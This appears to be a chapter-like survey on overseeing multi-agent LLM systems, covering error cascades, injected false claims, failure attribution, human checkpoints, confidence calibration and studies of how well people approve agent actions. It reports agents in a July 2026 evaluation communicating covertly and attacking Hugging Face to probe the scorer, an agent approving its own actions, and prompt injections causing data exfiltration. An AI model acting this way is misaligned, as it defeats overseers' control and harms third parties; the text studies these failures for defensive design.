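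Whether a system passes the threshold depends on its size as well as its shape. At these rates, a mesh passes it with its fifth agent and a star with its tenth worker. In the full equation, an error past the threshold spreads more slowly as fewer agents remain to adopt the claim, so it does not necessarily take over. The five-agent mesh settles at a probability of about 22%.

### Assumptions and measured runs

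In the model, every agent has the same two rates in every round, and each message counts as an independent attempt to persuade. A real reviewer may correct more than a writer does, and three messages that repeat one source aren't independent. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a theoretical heuristic that can't guarantee the safety of a deployed system.

The model was fitted to counts of how many agents repeated a random codeword, taken from 20 runs per topology with five agents and five rounds each. The fitted curves came within about three to seven percentage points of the observed averages. This is a lenient test, because each curve has two adjustable rates and only the four rounds after the first to match. A meaningless codeword also can't be false, so agents have no reason to correct it. On traces of real attacks, where the claims were meaningful, the typical error was about 17 percentage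 points.

The fitted rates are very different from those in the worked example. Across the undefended runs, transmission ranged from 0.22 to 0.99 and correction from 0 to 0.10. In the five-agent star with the codeword, transmission was 0.67 and correction was 0, so βρ(A) was 1.34, far above the threshold, and every agent ended up repeating the codeword. A star therefore offers no protection when agents accept most of what they read and rarely correct it.

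The threshold is also misleading for pipelines. A chain in which messages travel only forwards has a spectral radius of zero, because no influence returns to its source. The formula therefore predicts no sustained growth, yet the codeword reached 92% of agents in Xie and colleagues' chain by passing once down the line, with nothing to remove it.

In a more realistic experiment, the first agent received an outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, including in designs with a reviewer. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did. These percentages measure how many agents adopted a particular claim, whereas Kim and colleagues' amplification figures estimated extra work.

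In the two star-shaped frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, an error that began with the orchestrator reached every agent. An error that began with a worker produced an infection rate of 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. An orchestrator can therefore contain a worker's mistake, but there is no agent above it to contain its own, so its instructions and summaries are the best place for an additional check.

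### Agreement without independent judgement

Some errors spread because agents defer to one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, examine teams in which one organisation controls every agent. Their analysis for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, identifies six ways in which such teams fail:

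- One agent's unreliable work passes to others and grows.
- Messages lose information, or conversations go in circles.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, which the report calls monoculture collapse.
- Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently, which it calls conformity bias.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or is trying to do.
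- Agents pursue sensible goals of their own that combine into a poor result for the organisation.

A multi-agent system can fail even when every agent in it passes its own tests. Reid and colleagues give the example of a personnel agent that processes a new employee and must coordinate with the agents for computer access and payroll. Suppose the personnel agent enters a provisional start date, and the other two treat it as final. If the person later declines the job, they will already be on the payroll and have computer access, even though each agent followed its instructions.

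Nechepurenko and Shuvalov looked for conformity and related faults in forecasts by comparing five ways of coordinating agents. Claude Opus 4.6, without web search, estimated probabilities for 100 yes-or-no prediction markets that had resolved after its training data ended. In one market, peer critique silenced a minority that had been right. In another, a pipeline produced an overconfident forecast.

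A claim can sound more certain at each step of a pipeline because agents drop its qualifications. In the library example, an analyst might write that visits were "probably 47,400, but the last quarter is provisional". The writer shortens this to 47,400, and the editor describes the number as confirmed, although no agent has found new evidence.

Forecasts make this measurable. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a type of event happens 60% of the time, a forecast of 60% has an average score of 0.24. A pipeline that forecasts 80% from the same evidence averages 0.28. Two designs can have the same overall score but different faults. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a standard decomposition of the score to separate miscalibration like this pipeline's from a failure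 to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

They had predicted how each of the five designs would differ on these measures, and three predictions held in the expected direction. However, no difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two markets are useful examples of how a team goes wrong, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

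Agents that share a model can make the same mistakes even when they don't influence one another. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only 0.1% of faults. Now suppose the model never recognises 8% of faults, and the reviewers' other misses are independent. Each reviewer still misses 10%, but about 8% of faults get past all three, so adding two reviewers removes only a fifth of the misses.

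### Malicious instructions passed between agents

An attacker needs access to only one source that one agent reads. If a comment hidden in the library's spreadsheet misleads the worker that opens it, the worker may repeat the comment in its report. The orchestrator then receives the attacker's text from one of its own workers. Unless the report records where each statement came from, the orchestrator can't distinguish a finding from an instruction the attacker planted.

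Xie and colleagues found that how a false claim was presented greatly affected whether it reached the final product. A bare claim rarely did, although in one combination of framework and task it did so 46.7% of the time. When they presented the claim as company policy or as already verified, the attack succeeded in 85% to 100% of tasks in five of the six frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both have a star topology, so the rules for routing and reusing messages also matter.

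They also built a defence that splits every message between agents into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It sends claims that contradict the record back to the agent that wrote them. Depending on the setting, it labels other new claims as uncertain or checks them against a knowledge base. The table gives averages over three frameworks. A result is usable if it is finished and free of the false claim.

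| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Usable results | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim record, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim record, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Guardrail that checks whole messages (AGrail) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

The two percentages need separate columns because, as the guardrail shows, a defence can keep a false claim out of the result by preventing the team from finishing. In a further test, Xie and colleagues left the screening on but turned off the guardrail's ability to block or return a claim. Only 3.1% of results were then free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% without a defence. An overseer who receives warnings but can't stop a message may help just as little.

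The claim record is probably somewhat less effective than these results suggest. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base themselves, and an organisation may have no such reference for the questions it gives to agents. The researchers also didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence or tamper with the agents' tools.

### When a second agent is a real check

Checking can improve results substantially, as it did when ChatDev rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. The gain depends on how well the checker tells good work from bad.

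Suppose an agent writes 100 drafts, of which 20 are wrong. A checker catches 70% of the wrong drafts and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones. It accepts 72 right drafts and six wrong ones, so the error rate among accepted drafts falls from 20% to 7.7%. Another checker, given the same 100 drafts, also rejects 10% of the right ones but catches only 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 72 right drafts and 18 wrong ones, so it adds cost and returns ten drafts, but the error rate among accepted drafts is still 20%.

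A checker needs evidence beyond the draft, such as the original sources or test results. If the checker of the library's report receives only the analyst's summary, it can find a contradiction in the summary, but it can't discover that the analyst opened the wrong spreadsheet. A checker should also have both the user's original instructions and the orchestrator's assignment.

The checker should reach its own conclusion before it reads the other agent's reasoning, because a fluent explanation can lead it to the same mistake. A different model may catch mistakes the first would miss, but two models can share training data and weaknesses. An external test or calculation is better still where one is available. The program must also enforce a rejection so that the orchestrator cannot ignore it.

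A developer can measure how independent a checking agent is from the writing agent. One way is to insert known errors into the writing agent's drafts, ask both agents to review them, and count the errors that only the checker catches.

### Finding the agent and step responsible

When a single agent fails, an overseer has one trace to read. When a team fails, the overseer must reconstruct what information each agent had and when, often with no indication of where to start. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. Several LLM judges given the same final answers and reference solutions could still disagree about the cause of a failure.

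Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the step responsible for a failure as the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but an overseer shouldn't accept a model's explanation of a failure without checking the trace.

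Human experts agree well when a failure has one known cause. For *Aegis* (2025), researchers inserted errors of the 14 MAST types into runs, and three experts who didn't know which error had been inserted named the cause with a kappa of 0.85. Experts agree less consistently on natural failures. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had several experts mark the faulty steps in each run and explain their choices. They agreed unanimously on some steps but disagreed about whether others were failures. In the AppWorld login, for example, one expert could blame the phone agent's silence and another the supervisor's failure to ask, and correcting either might have saved the task.

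Long traces make all this slower. At one line per second, a trace of 15,000 lines takes over four hours to read. Organisations will therefore want models to read traces first, but models miss failures. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark implicit failures, which are faults in the process of a run, in 1,828 traces. Two people then audited 45 of these and found 21 more failures in 11 of them. Only five of the 21 were found by both people, so careful human readers miss many failures too.

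Reading samples of each agent's work doesn't solve the problem either. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. It places checks on the instructions each agent receives, the hand-overs between agents and the criteria for the finished result. In the example of the new employee's salary and password, the useful check is at the hand-over, where the start date lost its provisional status.

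Finding the faulty step doesn't settle who is responsible for the failure. An agent can't compensate anyone or answer to a regulator, so responsibility falls on people and organisations, such as those who wrote the instructions, granted the permissions or decided to run the system without a check. A company that controls the whole system can assign these responsibilities in advance. They are harder to assign when the agents belong to different companies, because each company may hold only part of the trace and each agent may have done what its own company wanted.

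### The July 2026 evaluation incident

An overseer can also be wrong about which agents are communicating. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. During the evaluation, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, the main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

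OpenAI had designed what Kim and colleagues call an independent topology, but the agents operated with something closer to a shared blackboard. Any risk estimate based on the design would have used the wrong graph. In the cascade model, the graph's spectral radius is zero when agents can't read one another and 1,199 when 1,200 agents all read the same board.

Tracing the attack to its source was also slow. It ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

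A diagram of permitted messages therefore shows only how agents are meant to communicate, and an overseer has to test whether they communicate in other ways. Any file, database or website that one agent can write to and another can read is a possible channel. One test, adapted from Xie and colleagues' codeword, is to give a single agent a random marker and search the other agents' traces for it. If the marker turns up, the agents have a connection that the diagram doesn't show.

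## Where people enter the system and what they decide

An overseer who finds a wrong assumption in a trace, or a channel between agents that shouldn't exist, needs a way to act on it. Their options depend on where the developer has let people intervene and whether the run pauses for them.

### Seven places for a person

In the task of correcting the library's annual report, a person could hold any of seven places.

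| Place | In the library example | Does the run wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | Ask for the right number of visits and put the appendix off limits | Yes, it can't start without a goal |
| Answering questions | Tell the agent which of two spreadsheets is final | Usually |
| Editing the plan | Add a check of every sentence that compares 2025 with 2024 | Only if the program requires acceptance |
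| Approving a single action | Allow the edit to chapter 3 | Yes |
| Monitoring, with power to interrupt | Stop the agent when it starts to edit the appendix | No |
| Taking over | Type the correction by hand, then return control | Yes |
| Judging the result | Compare the finished report with the spreadsheet | The run has ended |

A person is in the loop if the run stops until they decide, and on the loop if it continues while they watch and can interrupt. In after-the-fact review, the run has already ended. The deletion at PocketOS happened too fast for anyone watching to stop it, but a required approval would have given someone the chance to refuse it. After-the-fact review can still prevent harm if the result has no effect until somebody accepts it, as with a draft report, but a reviewer can't take back an email that the agent has already sent.

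*A Survey on Large Language Model based Human-Agent Systems* (Zou, Huang et al., 2025) groups what people contribute into information, feedback and control. Information includes missing facts and preferences, and control is the power to redirect, override or stop the agent. The survey classifies feedback by timing (before, during or after the task), level of detail and type. A rating is easy to collect but gives the agent little idea of what to change. A direct correction is more informative but takes more effort. Guidance, such as an instruction or a demonstration, can prevent a mistake, but the person has to know in advance what they want. An agent can also infer feedback from behaviour, which takes no effort from the person but is ambiguous. If a librarian closes the report straight after an edit, she may be satisfied or may have run out of time.

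Zou and colleagues also distinguish "lazy" users, who give little more than a verdict, from "informative" ones, who explain, demonstrate or do part of the task. The interface can limit which kind of user a person is able to be, since even an expert can give only a verdict on a screen whose only buttons are approve and reject.

### How a checkpoint works

Suppose the library's program requires approval for every edit.

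1. The model requests an edit to chapter 3. The program recognises that this tool needs approval and doesn't run it.
2. The program saves the history and the pending request, then stops. It makes no model calls while it waits, because the model will read the saved history when the run resumes.
3. The program shows a librarian the proposed edit and some evidence, such as the old sentence, the new one and the quarterly figures.
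4. The librarian approves, rejects or changes the edit and can add a reason.
5. The program adds her decision to the history. It carries out an approved edit and records the result. After a rejection, it leaves the report alone and the model chooses another action.

With vₜ for the person's decision, the history from the earlier formula grows by one more item:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, vₜ, oₜ)

After an approval, oₜ is E(aₜ) as before. After a rejection, the environment never receives aₜ, and oₜ records only that nothing happened. If the program left the decision out of the history, the model might output the same edit again on the next turn.

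The librarian can take days to respond, and her approval applies to the situation she saw. Suppose the agent requests the edit on Friday and a branch corrects its fourth-quarter figure over the weekend. If the librarian approves the request on Monday, the program inserts an outdated total. To prevent this, the program can record the versions of the files the request depends on, check them just before executing it, and ask for approval again if any have changed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of safety-critical systems in which stale data, ambiguous hand-overs to people and coordination delays contributed more to several failures than model errors did.

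The evidence on the screen can also leave out something important. If the model writes the summary, any misunderstanding of the action will carry over into it. If the agent at PocketOS had asked for approval in its own words, the request might have read "delete a staging volume", and a careful engineer could have agreed. The program should therefore show the exact request and add facts it has looked up itself, such as which systems use the volume and whether a separate backup exists.

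### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a choice separate from the agent's capability, since even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action. It names each of its five levels after the user's role.

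| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct all the work and call on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and the shared work, and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Give feedback, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve consequential actions and resolve obstacles |
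| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, the agent may ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it chooses a short, bullet-pointed format and asks only for confirmation. An approver therefore makes fewer decisions than a consultant and sees fewer of the alternatives. They list rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4.

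An agent's autonomy level alone doesn't show that a person is involved, because Feng and colleagues' "user" can be another AI agent. A level 4 worker whose orchestrator approves every request may run without any human decision. Feng and colleagues also propose measuring autonomy by running an agent alone, then adding user involvement until it passes a benchmark. This fits poorly with their definition, because an agent that could pass alone would rate as level 5 even if its developer had designed it to ask for approval.

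The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng and colleagues' levels, traces graded scales of this kind to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The names vary between scales. In an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, listed in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" at level 2 is the AI, which contributes only when a person calls on it.

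### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, lets people enter at all seven places. Its orchestrator directs agents for browsing, coding and handling files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The orchestrator treats the user as another member of the team and can assign them a step.

In one example, an employee wants to book a shuttle to work. The orchestrator writes a plan in plain language, and the employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up point. Nothing runs until the employee accepts the plan. During the booking, the employee takes control of the browser to choose a different seat and then hands it back. The system later asks the employee to enter the payment details and approve the booking. If the plan stops working, the orchestrator writes a new one, which also needs the employee's approval. The system periodically saves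 the agents' state so that the employee can resume the session later.

A component called the action guard decides which actions need approval. The developer marks each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, since it can open a menu or place an order, so a separate LLM call judges whether to ask for approval. One system can therefore have different levels of autonomy for different actions.

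Approving a plan gives less control than it appears to. Mozannar and colleagues found that agents often did more within a step than its description implied. The action guard still checks those extra actions, but it lets through any it classifies as harmless.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of human help on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, using an LLM to simulate the user.

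| Arrangement (agents running on GPT-4o) | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% |
| Simulated user with a stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% |
| Simulated user with GPT-4o and a human-written plan for each question | 51.9% |

The results show that a better-informed partner can help, but they don't measure what real people would contribute. The human-written plans often contained the answer. The simulated user revealed it in about 6% of the tasks that the system answered itself, and the system relied on that user for the final answer in 18% of tasks. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the simulated user answering for the agents. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a stronger agent might gain less from the same help.

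Real people took part only in a small usability study, in which 12 participants each supervised three tasks at once. They rated the system as easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it often. Many edited the plans to add their own preferences. Half thought that adding an item to a shopping cart shouldn't need approval, and several wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but accepted the result anyway. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own judgement.

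Mozannar and colleagues also ran 24 attacks on the system, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None succeeded against the default configuration, which combines approvals with isolated software environments and a browser without the user's passwords. When the researchers disabled these protections, hidden instructions led the agent to send out private keys. In one case the agent logged in to its own web interface to approve its actions, so approvals work as a check only if the agent can't reach the controls that grant them.

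### Who starts the contact

A person can interrupt a run to react to a problem that no developer foresaw, but only while watching the run. Many participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to leave tasks running in the background, which is also when an agent saves people the most time.

A rule can trigger a request for human input without anyone watching the system. For example, Magentic-UI asks the user before it visits a website outside the user's list. In the workflow products that Weber surveyed, a checkpoint can apply to every run, or only when the system flags a decision as critical or its confidence falls below a threshold. Weber notes that no one inspects intermediate results outside these checkpoints. A rule based on the type of action doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it covers only the cases its author thought of.

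The agent can also ask for help, if it recognises when it needs it. In Magentic-UI, the orchestrator is instructed to try the other agents before it turns to the user. Mozannar and colleagues settled on this wording by trying out the system, because they had no reliable measure of when to interrupt someone. The system failed on about 70% of the GAIA questions when working alone, but it asked for help on only 10% when the better-informed simulated user was available.

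### Can stated confidence trigger a request?

Developers could have an agent estimate its chance of success and call a person when the estimate is low. A fixed threshold works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that tasks with a stated 80% chance succeed about 80% of the time. Estimates that only rank tasks correctly meet a weaker requirement, but they still let a person review the doubtful tasks first. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

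In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested both properties on 100 difficult programming tasks. Each model wrote code, and a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after reviewing the code | Ranking before the work | Ranking after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
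| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code made no difference to the ranking beyond the margin of error, and the estimates were far too high. A drop in confidence during a run was no more useful. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this only lowered all estimates by about the same amount, but for the other two models it may also have improved the ranking.

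Newer models have replaced all three, but a more recent measurement found the same problem. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate its chance of success at every step while it answered 300 HotpotQA questions. It answered 71.7% correctly. Its estimates were about 25 percentage points too high early in the runs and 61 points too high late in them, although the late figure is based on only 13 estimates. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search, which return unreliable evidence, make agents systematically overconfident.

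A developer can recalibrate the estimates against past results. If runs with a stated 90% chance of success succeeded only 40% of the time, the program can treat 90% as 40%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs this correction before it is used as a probability. However, recalibration can't fix a bad ranking. Lin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on household tasks, where its estimates ranked runs worse than chance. After recalibration, the forecast was close to 11% at every step. Successful runs were shorter than failed ones, so they made up 32% of the runs but only 11% of the steps. The forecast was therefore almost perfectly calibrated over steps, but it didn't help identify the runs that needed attention.

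Training can make an agent's confidence a better predictor of failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for confidence that matched the final outcome of recorded runs. Its ranking score rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did at least as well in two of them. In further training on live runs, the model learned mainly to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such a signal is better suited to assigning tasks at the start than to stopping a run halfway.

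The agent's stated confidence is therefore too weak to be the only trigger. Fixed rules should cover actions that could cause a large or irreversible loss. For other actions, the measured error rate on similar past tasks is a safer starting point than the agent's own estimate.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an action is wrong with probability p, and a wrong action causes a loss L. A review costs c, and the reviewer catches a fraction d of the errors. The expected cost is

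without review: pL
with review: c + p(1 − d)L

The review is worthwhile if the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

With an error rate of 2%, a loss of 1,000 per error and a cost of 5 per review, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 18 per review, so the review is worthwhile. A reviewer who catches 10% prevents an expected loss of only 2, less than the cost of the review. Review breaks even when the reviewer catches 25% of errors.

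These numbers are illustrative, and the rule leaves out wrongly rejected actions and delay. If the better reviewer also rejects 5% of correct actions, the review stops being worthwhile once each wrong rejection costs more than about 265. The review cost is easier to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, multiplies reviewers' time by their hourly pay.

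*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a confidence threshold of 1 − c/L, which is the same rule for a reviewer who catches every error. In the example, the agent should then ask whenever its confidence is below 99.5%. If the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, the threshold drops to 95%. Whether the agent should ask can therefore depend on a difference of a few percentage points, and current confidence estimates are far less precise than that. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of its chance of success before it started work averaged 99%, but it succeeded on 22% of tasks.

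Handing the whole task to a person requires comparing their reliability with the agent's, because their errors replace the agent's. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the reliability of whoever takes over in its threshold for a handover. If the person would do the task correctly 95% of the time and the agent 98%, a handover makes a correct result less likely, though the person might still be useful as a reviewer.

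Timing also affects what a request for help can achieve. Lin and colleagues point out that when two runs are equally likely to fail, a short question may save one while the other has already done something irreversible. In their household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B made its first error about a third of the way through a run, on average, and its stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. The agent recovered the lost progress in about 60% of these runs, but only 10% of them succeeded, because it had used too many of its 50 steps on the repair. A checkpoint triggered only by visible trouble would usually have come too late.

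## How well people oversee agents in practice

In the previous section's example, a review was worthwhile only if the reviewer caught more than 25% of errors. In a 2026 Anthropic test, 1,053 people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

### What users of Claude Code approve

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an announcement from August 2026. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a language model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions instead. Anthropic wrote the announcement to justify making this mode the default, and its *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode in the terminal and in the editor VS Code. The company reports that business customers produce about 25% more code changes with auto mode, so it has a commercial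 interest in how human reviewers compare with the classifier.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had put the figure at 93%. As Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a perfect reviewer would approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that exempts shell commands from approval. Many of these rules allow the agent to run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

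### A test with planted commands

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study of how people respond to a dangerous request. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command did not run either way.

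The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they did worse on the commands for which a second reviewer would have been most useful.

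Testers also caught fewer planted commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many similar requests. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low average, because testers missed about five out of six planted commands even at the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the planted command, so part of the decline may come from differences between the people who saw it early and those who saw it late.

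The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users. Knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. Neither effect seems likely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action that a model graded as seriously harmful and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the people and tasks in each group.

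### What the prompt shows

A reviewer can also miss a danger because the approval request doesn't contain the evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

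Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
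| Also the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is unclear whether reorganising that information helped, because the 95% interval for that step runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best interface, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

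With the shortest prompt, the volunteers still caught 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. This is probably partly because the tasks were different and partly because half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers cause to suspect each one. A developer, by contrast, may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears.

### Plans and single actions

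Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, since users can compare a plan with what they want before work starts, while a shell command in the middle of a run is harder to relate to the goal.

Some of the difference may follow from size alone. Suppose a user would reject each action with an independent probability of 3%, and rejects a plan if it contains at least one such action. A plan with 16 actions would then fail

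1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

of the time, without any extra attention from the user. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have noticed a danger. Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans, so its figures don't show how many of these a user would catch.

The result still favours asking users for fewer, larger decisions, since a user who sends back two plans in five is making use of the checkpoint. But approving a plan can't replace limits on individual actions, because agents can go beyond an approved step, as they did in Magentic-UI.

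### How experienced users supervise

Users can also supervise an agent by watching and interrupting it. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a February study, researchers compared Claude Code accounts with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn here is the agent's work between starting and stopping, not one pass through the loop.)

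Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to stepping in when something needs correction. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user. Some of the change may therefore reflect who keeps using the product. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). The interruptions show that users are paying attention, but not how often they stop a dangerous action in time.

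People were less involved in harder tasks. Among requests from other companies' software, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These figures may be too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The August test supports this, since most approvals under such a rule would catch little. The test doesn't show that monitoring works better, though, and at PocketOS monitoring would have been too slow.

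### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that reviewer fatigue is only part of the problem. Users must pursue their own goals while following a fast stream of plans, tool calls and explanations. As the agent takes over more of the work, users get less practice at it and understand less of what is happening. They are then least prepared to intervene when it matters most, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an "irony of automation".

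They add that training could make this worse. A tired reviewer tends to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If a developer trains the next model on those approvals, the model will learn to write more plans like these, which discourage scrutiny further.

Their paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from older automation and chatbots, including early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an LLM. It also cites a study of agent use, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

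Anthropic's data partly support the argument. The fall in detection from 17% to 5% fits the claim that repeated approvals wear people down within a session. It isn't evidence of lasting skill loss, because Anthropic didn't test the same people months apart. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which is some evidence against the idea that they become passive, although frequent interruptions don't prove good judgement. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and neither Anthropic study tests it.

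They recommend combining several remedies:

- Have people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Reserve approvals for decisions that need human judgement, and group related actions into one review.
- Plant known errors to check whether reviewers catch them, and watch for review times that shrink while approvals stay high.
- Have people regularly do the underlying task without AI.
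- Schedule breaks and rotate reviewers.
- Keep people from approving work that they benefit from, and don't reward them for volume.

Anthropic's tester study shows that planting errors can reveal poor attention that can't be seen from an approval rate alone. An organisation could test its own reviewers this way, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

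They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They accept that such tools are part of the solution, but argue that explanations can create false trust and that no interface removes the effects of long sessions. Hossain and colleagues' results are consistent with both points. Their best interface more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the shortest prompt, but decisions with it took about twice as long.

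### Experiments that combine people and AI

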